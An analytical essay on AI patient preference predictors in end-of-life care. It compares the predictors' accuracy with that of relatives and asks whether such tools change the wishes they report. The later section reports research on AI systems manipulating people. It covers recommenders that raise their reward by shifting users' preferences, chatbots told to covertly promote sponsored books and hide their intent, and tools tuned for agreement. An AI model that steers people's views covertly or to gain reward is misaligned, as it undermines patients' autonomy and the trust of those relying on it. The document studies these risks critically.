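Goldberg and colleagues propose "Values In the Model" labels for AI tools, similar to nutrition labels on food. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a label could disclose whether a system favours aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm, and whether its developer trained it to recommend more interventions. Testers would run the system on a library of difficult cases and report how often it agrees with most patients, clinicians or insurers. In one such case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements. Clinicians split 47 to 53 on whether to respect her autonomy or prevent imminent harm with a feeding tube, and 14 language models were also divided. Given such disagreement, a label can show a hospital whose values a system resembles but can't certify that those values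 are right.

One label per model would be too crude, because a model's default can vary by case. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2's default was 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case. Chandak and colleagues also say that their results apply only to the versions they tested. A label for a predictor should also show what the system answers without any personal data, so that a family can see how much the widow's 72 per cent differs from that answer.

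Instructions alone seem to do little to correct a model's bias. Basu tried six prompting methods on GPT-5.2, including having it score each treatment against the patient's values, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. Making the model list the patient's values first made it slightly less responsive to them. The test used only 13 versions of one case, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

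Changing the base model may not help much either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original data. The highest correlation in any setup, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Consulting several models could at least reveal disagreement, as Chandak and colleagues suggest. But somebody has to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers, and models trained on similar text may share its faults.

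Developers can also adjust a model to fit particular people. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes the Human Values Project, which tests how well models match decisions made in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities. It also tests whether developers can adjust the models to local values. *SYN-DIGITS* proposes using real people's responses to learn how simulated ones go wrong, then correcting the model's answers. If twins consistently overstate how willing people are to accept help, this method could lower the estimates. But both approaches need answers from people like the patient, and those answers are missing for groups underrepresented in records.

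Collecting data from people who rarely appear in surveys is probably the most useful long-term remedy, and the kind of data matters more than the amount. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. A few hundred careful interviews with these people about life support might therefore improve a predictor more than another million appointment notes. But people with good reason to distrust hospitals may not want to take part. Ahmad recommends principles developed for Indigenous data, under which the community shares in the benefits and has authority over how others use its data.

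The influence of the person typing needs a different solution. In the paediatric cases, Mishra and colleagues told three models to treat the patient as the main beneficiary and to explain why an inappropriate request was wrong. When caregivers combined a wish for worse care with a particular style of persuasion, this instruction cut inappropriate advice from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely changed it for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. A hospital shouldn't rely on such an instruction. It could have a clinician from outside the family enter one neutral question, with the son's and daughter's accounts attached under their names, and allow no further attempts to sway the answer. The clinician could then remove each account in turn to see how much the 72 per cent figure depends on it.

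## How predictions compare with those of relatives

Relatives and software can both be biased, so researchers compare them by counting how often each gives the answer the patient would give. Researchers can't ask patients like the widow, so they recruit people who still have capacity, describe an illness that would take it away, and ask whether they would want a particular treatment. Each person's surrogate then predicts the answer independently. Shalowitz and colleagues quote a scenario close to the widow's case. A major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery unlikely. The question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped.

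### How well relatives do

In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of this type, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the review's confidence interval ran from 63 to 72 per cent, and accuracy depended heavily on the question. Surrogates were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health but only 58 per cent about treatment in dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists agreement rates from 33 to 100 per cent across studies, with a median of 71.

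The 2006 review found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates. *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns older couples, describes similar results for advance care planning. It adds that conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which may mean that surrogates become more confident but not more accurate.

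Some studies have linked conversation to better predictions, though. The dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher did better than those who had not. Both studies are small, but the second suggests that having a researcher lead the discussion may help, since a researcher knows which questions to ask and most families do not.

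Some of the surrogates' mistakes have causes other than ignorance of the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which family members predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. It also cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A son with that focus might know that his mother would want a tracheostomy and still refuse it to spare her suffering.

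Relatives' own wishes can also affect the treatment they choose for a patient. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an experiment that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 people read two short cases about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. The patient had dementia in one case but not in the other. Participants endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 39.8 per cent of the cases without dementia and 21.5 per cent of those with it. People who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

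Many patients might themselves want less treatment if they had dementia, so the gap between 39.8 and 21.5 per cent need not be a mistake. But the researchers also varied whether the patient had an advance directive, and even when the directive requested life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for a patient with dementia. Substituted judgment does not justify that difference. However, respondents were answering a survey about strangers, and the case descriptions left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to recommend less treatment for patients with dementia, but not how often real relatives would misjudge what a patient wants.

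### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose 100 patients face the same decision, and 70 would refuse treatment while 30 would want it. A model predicts correctly for 65 of the 70 who would refuse but only 5 of the 30 who would want treatment. Relatives predict correctly for 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. A third method always predicts "refuse".

| | Right about the 70 who would refuse | Right about the 30 who want treatment | Overall accuracy |
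|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 65 | 5 | 70% |
| Relatives | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Always "refuse" | 70 | 0 | 70% |

All three are 70 per cent accurate. But if doctors follow the model, 25 of the 30 patients who want treatment will not get it, compared with 9 if they follow the relatives. Doctors who follow the relatives will more often make the opposite mistake, treating 21 people who would have refused.

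The example also helps interpret the widow's 72 per cent. The model predicts "refuse" for 90 patients and is right about 65 of them, which is also 72 per cent. A doctor who already knew that 70 per cent of such patients refuse would learn almost nothing from that prediction.

A statistic called kappa corrects for part of this problem. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side gives each answer, then

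kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, it is 0.12 for the model and 0.36 for the relatives, so the relatives know considerably more about what each person wants, although the two are equally accurate.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates considered four decisions about stroke treatment. Overall, the surrogates' answers matched the patients' 76.5 per cent of the time. In the first scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, the surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18 in this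 scenario and no higher in the other three.

The surrogates also did worse than the majority answer in the second scenario, which offered a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug. They were right for 87 per cent of the patients, whereas assuming that everyone would decline would have been right for 90.5 per cent. The surrogates identified two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

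Relatives can still be useful when a constant answer is more accurate overall, because they sometimes identify a patient with an unusual wish, which the constant answer never does. Even relatives who only project their own wishes onto the patient provide some information in a close family. If 70 per cent of people would refuse, such a relative would agree with the patient 58 per cent of the time even if their views were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and more often if they shared a religion or an outlook.

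Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. The crude rule that Shalowitz and colleagues devised in 2007, which used no information about the individual, predicted 78.5 per cent of choices correctly. Surrogates scored 78.4 per cent on the same scenarios, although their overall figure was 68 per cent. Shalowitz and colleagues think many of these scenarios were easier than the ones they had to leave out, because these concerned current health or familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation.

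### A predictor trained on a Swiss survey

Starke, Jox and their colleagues avoided this last difficulty by comparing their prototype's predictions with those of partners for the same people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of health and ageing. Three models predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. The first used only demographic facts, the second used information likely to be in an electronic health record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

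The developers tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models outperformed the participants' partners.

This is the best direct evidence so far that a computer can predict preferences more accurately than the people who would normally decide, and the sample was sizeable and representative of the population. But the published summary omits the partners' accuracy and the share of participants who wanted resuscitation. In the same survey programme, 65.2 per cent of the 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over who answered in 2019 and 2020 wanted to be resuscitated (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is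 Associated with Higher Preferences*).

If the prototype's sample was similar, a program that answered "resuscitate" for everybody would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would have been right for only five or six more patients in every hundred. The model's advantage over the partners would also mean less than it seems, because the stroke study shows that surrogates can be less accurate than a constant answer. The demographic model may therefore have beaten the partners mostly by predicting the majority answer. This would be settled by counting how many of the people who would refuse resuscitation the model and the partners each identified.

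The survey answers may also reflect misunderstandings. A 70-year-old in Switzerland who receives CPR outside hospital has a less than 8 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive. Meier and colleagues asked respondents to choose among four ranges for this chance, and only 9.3 per cent chose the correct one, 0 to 25 per cent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics. The question about resuscitation also didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care, so some people may have thought that refusing meant being abandoned.

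A model trained on answers from people who weren't told the survival rate can predict those answers accurately and still misrepresent what people would want if they knew it. Partners' predictions are scored against the same answers, so a partner who correctly thinks "she would say no if a doctor explained it to her" could lose a point. Earp and colleagues' aim of predicting a person's deeper values would favour this partner over the model, but the scoring favours the model. Researchers could fix this fairly easily by telling participants the survival rate before asking.

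### Language models that learn from a person's choices

Survey models need data from thousands of people, but a language model might learn one person's priorities from a few of her past choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, using a discrete choice experiment. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost to the patient. They used answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions.

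GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers from the other 28. Its accuracy was 70.5 per cent when the 28 example questions were the same for every patient and 69.9 per cent when they were chosen at random. In a separate test with fewer examples, accuracy was 53 per cent with five, hardly better than chance, and 64 per cent with ten, after which it levelled off. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously.

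Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogates took part in their study. The figure usually cited for surrogates' accuracy, 68 per cent, comes from studies that asked different questions, mostly about life-saving treatment, so nobody knows how well relatives would have predicted these choices.

In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a conference abstract from May 2026, the same team says that patients in the earlier data had similar preferences. The first experiment therefore could not show whether GPT-4 can tell one patient from another. For the follow-up, the researchers created 605 synthetic patients with differing priorities, based on real answers about which donor kidney to accept. Each patient made six choices, each between two kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted one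 of the six choices with 75.5 per cent accuracy after seeing one other choice, 78.2 per cent after three and 80.0 per cent after five.

GPT-4 can't learn much about a person from one choice between two kidneys, so most of the 75.5 per cent probably reflects what nearly everyone prefers, such as a kidney that works for longer. The 4.5 points added by four more examples may be closer to what it learned about the individual. A test with no examples would have made this clearer. GPT-4's average stated confidence, between about 76 and 79 out of 100, was close to its accuracy. That is encouraging, although its confidence could still be badly off for particular patients.

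Using synthetic patients also limits how high any score can go, because the team generated the kidney choices from a statistical model that includes chance. Under the simple choice formula, even someone who knew a patient's values exactly would predict the patient's choice correctly only 73 per cent of the time when one option leads by one unit of value. A score of 80 per cent might therefore be close to the best possible result, or well below it. Real patients are also inconsistent, but they may have reasons that no formula includes, and a test on synthetic data omits them.

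In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), real people chose which of two patients, both strangers to them, should receive a donated kidney, given facts such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one set of 14 choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. The share for eight language models was between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. Models that behave like this will do well on plain accuracy but regularly mispredict the choices of people in the minority, as in the invented example above.

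Training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to the population as a whole, but matching individuals was harder. When Dickerson and colleagues put 20 example decisions in the prompt, the language models showed little or no systematic improvement, while a small neural network fitted to the choices reached 82.4 per cent. This seems to conflict with the improvement that Cheng and colleagues saw. One possible explanation is that a language model is already biased towards certain kidney recipients and 20 examples aren't enough to overcome that, whereas the small network starts with no such bias.

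A simple fitted model may be better for choices that differ in a few measurable ways, and it is also cheaper and easier to inspect. Language models have the advantage with emails and conversations, which a small network can't use until someone turns them into numbers. Stronger models have been released since all of these experiments, and they may well learn more from the same examples, although changing the base model brought no clear gain in the digital-twin study.

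In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues tested language models on written values instead of past choices. They invented 50 incapacitated patients who needed an urgent decision and gave each one five value profiles in various formats, including numerical rankings, written questionnaires and free-text narratives. Three experts rated the models' recommendations, which averaged 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Of the formats tested, short free-text narratives worked best.

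Those ratings can't be converted into a percentage of correct predictions because there were no real patients whose choices could be compared with the predictions. No relatives attempted the task either. The models also misidentified the treatment under discussion in 6 of the 50 cases. For the widow, such an error might mean getting advice about a feeding tube when the question was about a tracheostomy.

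### A small test with relatives, and a figure that is easy to misread

An August 2026 test of a personal predictor called P4-DT did include relatives. In 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the system matched the patients' choices 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for the surrogates. When surrogates saw the system's output, their accuracy rose to 61.7 per cent.

A gap of nearly 27 points is large, but 12 pairs is a very small sample. The percentages are consistent with 60 predictions, five for each pair, of which the system got 49 right and the surrogates 33. If so, two pairs in which the system was always right and the surrogate always wrong would account for 10 answers of the 16-answer difference. These surrogates also did worse than the 68 per cent average, perhaps because the questions were hard or they happened to know less than most surrogates.

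The 61.7 per cent is in some ways the more important result, since most supporters want families to use a prediction, not be replaced by it. Seeing the output closed only a quarter of the gap. These surrogates seem to have disregarded the system quite often, even when it was right, although Starke and Jox had feared that surrogates would be unable to disregard an accurate system. With so few people this is only a hint, but a hospital can't assume that families using a system will be as accurate as the system alone.

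The project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the medical school of the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. It gives no result for relatives, so the figure does not show whether the prototype predicts better than they do.

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and used the interviews to personalise a language model. They also asked participants the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how often people repeated their own answers (test-retest consistency). The model's score was about 85 per cent of that rate. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a model that matches 68 per cent of their answers scores 85 per cent. This is the figure most likely to mislead, and Earp and colleagues cite it as an accuracy of about 85 per cent that approaches people's own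 reliability after two weeks, although Park and colleagues had already divided by that reliability.

Dividing by consistency is reasonable, because no system can be expected to predict a person better than she predicts herself. But the adjusted figure can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68 per cent, because surrogates' scores also fall when patients waver and nobody has adjusted for that. The questions also covered general attitudes and values, which may be easier or harder to predict than a person's wishes about a ventilator.

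### From a survey answer to a decision in intensive care

Nearly all of these results depend on imagined situations, which could favour either side. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the tests overstate surrogates' accuracy, because real surrogates have to absorb medical facts while grieving and short of sleep. But a surrogate in an experiment answers alone and usually at once, while the widow's children can compare memories, look for letters and question her doctors. The format probably helps software most, because a model trained on questionnaire answers is tested on more answers to the same questionnaire, and information about hospital patients doesn't come in that form.

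The choice of question matters at least as much. The Swiss question about cardiac arrest did not mention the patient's condition afterwards, and many people's answers depend on that condition. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a survey in which most seriously ill patients said they would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment. In another study, a majority rated incontinence, needing a breathing or feeding tube to live, and needing care from others as equal to or worse than death. Someone with these views could still tick "yes" to resuscitation because she pictured a full recovery. A model that predicted her "yes" correctly would be a poor guide to whether she would accept a tracheostomy.

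Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that the main reason no predictor had entered clinical practice 18 years after the first proposal is that developers have treated predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives. Such a predictor infers a few broad preferences and applies them regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. More personal data won't help if the output is still as general as "would refuse life support".

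The widow's case shows why their example, intensive care for severe brain injury, is a good one. On the third day her doctors may be unable to say whether she will ever speak again. By the tenth she may be following simple commands, or a scan may have ruled out any recovery. Each change alters what her children have to decide. They need to know what chance of speaking or living at home would make months of treatment worthwhile to her, and whether she would accept a trial of a few weeks. A single probability that she would refuse treatment, calculated on the day she arrived, would be out of date within a week.

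Ferrario and colleagues go too far when they call the barrier fundamentally a design problem and say that none of the much-debated epistemic, ethical and clinical challenges caused the delay. The developers of the Swiss prototype described it in 2025 as the first proof of concept using machine learning, and hospitals could not adopt a tool before anyone had built one. The criticism also fits some designs better than others. Rid and Wendler's proposed survey and discrete choice experiments both cover a range of prognoses, so their predictions could change as the patient's condition did. The criticism applies much more to the Swiss models, which predict one answer about cardiac arrest, though they were a first attempt and used the data available.

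Even a prediction that fits the decision has to reach the people who carry it out. The review of very old patients cites a study in which patients' stated end-of-life wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time. A hospital with a similar rate could improve its care more by checking its orders against what patients have said than by raising a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent.

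## Whether the system changes the wishes it reports

An accuracy test works only if the person's answer doesn't depend on the system's prediction. The widow's answer can't depend on it, because she is unconscious. But other people use these systems while they still have capacity, to draft a directive, rehearse a decision or find words on a communication aid. If the system helps someone form a preference, her later agreement no longer shows that it predicted her preference correctly, because she may be agreeing with a suggestion it has just given her.

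### What agreement with ACPAgent means

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes ACPAgent, a prototype that Kellie Sim, Kenny Choo and colleagues built in Singapore. They asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train it to speak for them. Each participant chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. Participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing, and decided in each whether they would want CPR. The software trained the agent by putting each person's preferences, along with their answers and feedback from the previous round, into a prompt for GPT-4o, without changing the model's weights.

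Participants recorded their own choice before ACPAgent showed them its recommendation and reasons. After reading these, they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). The recommendation matched their first choice in only 56 cases (74.7 per cent). In the other nine cases of agreement (12 per cent of the total), participants agreed with the recommendation after first choosing the opposite.

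If m is the share of first choices that the system matches, and s is the share of mismatches in which the person comes round, then

agreement = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is 0.747. Participants changed their minds to agree with ACPAgent in nine of the 19 mismatches, so s is 0.47 and agreement is 0.867. The 12 per cent figure therefore understates ACPAgent's influence, since participants changed their minds in nearly half the cases where they had disagreed with it.

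Even 74.7 per cent is not a clean measure of how well the system predicted people's choices, because from the second scenario onwards participants had already seen its reasoning about earlier ones. It is also not much better than ignoring individual differences. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices, while ACPAgent matched 56.

One man, who said he was new to advance care planning, accounted for three of the nine reversals. He refused CPR in the third scenario, wanted it in the fourth and refused it in the fifth. Each time, ACPAgent recommended the opposite, and he said that its recommendation matched what he would want. ACPAgent may have raised a good point in every round, but a hospital could not tell from his agreement whether to resuscitate him.

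The nine reversals are also hard to interpret because participants only said whether they agreed and did not choose again. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have found the reasoning sensible or not wanted to argue. Choo himself, in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, warns against treating 86.7 per cent as a measure of success, since it could reflect acquiescence or an agreeable model. One participant complained that ACPAgent was too agreeable and should have challenged him. NUS Medicine also reports 86.7 per cent for its P4 prototype, which appears to be the same result, since its page cites the ACPAgent paper. It does not explain there that participants had already seen the recommendations.

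Choo's larger worry is that someone who adopts a model's phrasing may adopt a position along with it, and may no longer be able to tell which values were their own. One participant said that she didn't know how to speak for herself, but that the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". She had already refused CPR in the first scenario before ACPAgent recommended anything. She refused it in the other four too, and ACPAgent agreed every time, so her decision probably did not come from the system, though her reasons may have. That matters if a doctor later uses those reasons to settle a question she never considered, such as whether she would accept a feeding tube.

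### Why a system can gain by changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already described a more systematic version of this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A video service may have more material for one taste than another, or may find that people with strong tastes watch more than people with mild ones. If its engineers train the system to maximise viewing over months, the system can score better by shifting users towards the tastes that produce it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever increases viewing.

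Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small numerical example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates that step at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every later helping at +100. Over H steps, the system's total score is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

Over ten steps that comes to 800. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, changing him scores higher whenever there are more than two steps. He ends up satisfied, so the system would do well in a survey of his satisfaction.

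Scoring everything by the preferences Bob had at the start would protect him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them, the system would keep recommending them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The same rule could harm a patient who has just lost the use of her legs and can't imagine a life worth living, because holding her to her first week's preferences would work against the adjustment that many people later make. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whether to count the preferences of the earlier self, the later self or some combination. All eight either allowed influence that seems objectionable or were so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

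In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. They approximate that development with a recommender that picks items at random. In simulations, a system trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and one that looked only at the next click did so less. Penalising departures from the "natural" path reduced the effect while still producing engagement. They noted, though, that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice. The comparison is also harder to make in care planning, because a nurse can't ask random questions about death the way a video service can show random videos, and whatever she does ask will have some influence.

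Nobody trained ACPAgent to win agreement, and there is no evidence that any medical predictor has learned to change patients' wishes. But a developer could accidentally create one that does by keeping whichever version users agree with most. Suppose a new version matches only 60 per cent of users' first choices but persuades them to accept its answer in 80 per cent of the mismatches. Agreement rises from 86.7 to 92 per cent, even though the new version predicts first choices less accurately.

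### Experiments on stated views

Most of the experimental evidence concerns politics, shopping and everyday dilemmas, not treatment. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that people who wrote with a slanted model afterwards reported views closer to the model's. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since tested this on a larger scale, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

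In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, and their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to it on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. About three in ten accepted none of the suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty weeks beforehand, so it could show that individuals' opinions had changed.

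Most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their views. The experiments did not test whether the shift lasted.

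*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested models instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. This is closer to the medical case, because the developers of a planning tool would presumably not slant it on purpose. Two hundred Americans advised strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a disabled sibling should move out. For one dilemma, 150 of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

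After the conversation, people put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on six-point ratings, a small to medium effect (d = 0.37 to 0.51), and came mainly from values related to personal success. All three models moved people in much the same direction, and how much people liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far they moved. People's advice also reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model. By the next task, which involved no AI, they no longer differed from the readers.

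The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect. Still, the result raises a concern about drafting a directive at the end of a chat. The widow wrote for years that old people should not burden their families. If a conversation had briefly made her own interests more prominent, she might have signed a directive that evening that she would have worded differently the next day.

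Commercial influence can be much stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did, and only 22.3 per cent of that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7 per cent), but fewer reported noticing bias (14.6 per cent).

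Longer use can change what people want from the technology. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who talked with an AI for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. It rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people assigned personal conversations and barely changed among those assigned non-personal ones. Supporters of prediction want people to say in advance whether a personal predictor may speak for them. Someone who has confided in one for a year may answer differently from someone who has not, and it isn't obvious which answer a hospital should prefer.

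Feeling in control offers people little protection against a system's influence. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant felt in control of the text, but two of them said they read each suggestion at first, came to trust the assistant, and then accepted suggestions without reading to the end. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated manipulative agents about as sound and informative as the others.

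When ACPAgent disagreed with participants, they changed their minds 47 per cent of the time. That is more often than in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, where people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. Those people changed their answer 32.7 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. ACPAgent's figure comes from only nineteen disagreements, too few for a serious comparison. But people might well change their minds more readily about CPR, because many have never thought about resuscitation before.

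### Influence that people want

People don't normally arrive at their wishes alone, even when no computer is involved. Skowron's friend who settles on fish for dinner forms that preference during the conversation, and patients form many of theirs while talking to doctors and relatives. A man in the ACPAgent workshops recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor something else. Another participant, who usually interpreted for her mother at appointments and feared making the wrong decision for her, hoped her mother could use such a tool to state her own wishes. For these families, a machine's influence might be smaller than the influence it replaced. Choo adds that for a growing number of people, the alternative to AI is a stranger or nobody.

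Good questions also help people discover what they think. One woman told the researchers that she would say yes to CPR if nobody explained the outcome, because she would assume that she would return to normal. She would refuse it if it meant a tube in intensive care until she died. She wanted the bot to point this out, which would change her answer. ACPAgent's participants had an information sheet stating that fewer than 17 per cent of hospital patients who receive CPR survive to go home. The answer someone gives after reading that is a better guide to her wishes than the one she would have given before.

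Rules that forbid all influence would therefore do harm, and mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions. If physiotherapy replaces Bob's conspiracy theories, the scores are still −100 and then +100, since a patient hates it for the first week and is glad of it for years afterwards. But most people would now want the system to push the patient towards it.

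### Telling help from steering

Of the differences between the physiotherapist and the bookseller, disclosure is the easiest to require. Users are owed it, but a notice saying that a planning tool may influence them would mainly protect the company that wrote it. The experiments suggest that disclosure protects users very little. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote them, 55.5 per cent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the label. The warnings in the autocomplete study also failed.

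Balanced options should help more, because they give the person something to disagree with. ACPAgent gave one recommendation with supporting reasons. It could instead have made the best case for each choice and asked which sounded more like the participant. Several participants disliked the bare yes or no, and one suggested showing percentages. But balance has limits. Rahman and colleagues' models were required to stay neutral and still influenced people. A model that presents both sides also selects which considerations to mention. One mother chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, so that her children would know somebody had tried. A tool that compared only survival, pain and cost could present a balanced case and still leave out her reason.

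Lasting endorsement is a better test. It would have detected the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, which was gone by the next task. To apply it, a person could decide whether to approve her directive a week after the conversation, with the chat closed. But lasting endorsement isn't enough, because Bob will endorse his conspiracy theories for as long as the system supplies them. The person should also still endorse the wish after learning how it arose, which is close to Christman's test of a preference's history.

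Salvi and colleagues came close to trying this. They offered participants a dollar in place of the book, then told them about the sponsorship and offered the dollar again. In the groups that faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have really liked it, since a randomly sponsored book can be a good one. It may also mean that a preference can survive the discovery that somebody planted it. A patient could pass the same test with a wish that a different chatbot would have reversed, so passing shows that she accepts the wish but doesn't show that she would have reached it without the system.

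The remaining question is who gains from the answer. A participant in Singapore said that his trust would depend on "who's running the bot, who owns the bot". Others valued ACPAgent because it seemed to have no stake in the outcome and no emotions to cloud its judgement. Software can't inherit from a patient, but its owner may be a hospital or an insurer with money at stake, as in the back-pain example. A developer who rewards agreement also gives the system something like a stake of its own. If a planning tool slightly favoured one choice, it might sway many of its users, and each of them would describe the result as her own wish.

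The neutral models in Rahman's study had nothing to sell and still weren't harmless. But having no stake does remove the pressure to make a system's influence stronger and harder to notice. That is a good reason to keep insurers and hospitals from paying for a directive-writing tool according to what users choose, and to keep developers from treating agreement as the goal. Recording what each person wanted before the system offered its view would at least let someone else see what changed.

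## How to check a model against the person

Nobody can check the widow's 72 per cent against her own answer now, or later if her doctors withdraw the ventilator. Earp and colleagues point out that this problem affects every method of predicting what an incapacitated patient would want, including asking her children. Her recovery would not fully solve it, because she may judge a stroke and months on a ventilator differently after living through them than when she had only imagined them.

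The model therefore has to be tested while the person still has capacity, or on other people. Earp and colleagues suggest starting with the imagined scenarios already used in studies of surrogates. Where possible, researchers would also study people who are close to losing capacity. They would give the system only data from before the loss, then compare its predictions with what the patients said shortly before it and, if they recovered, afterwards. This comes closer to real illness, but a result from other patients applies to the widow only if she resembles them, and people who volunteer for such studies have probably thought more about illness than she had.

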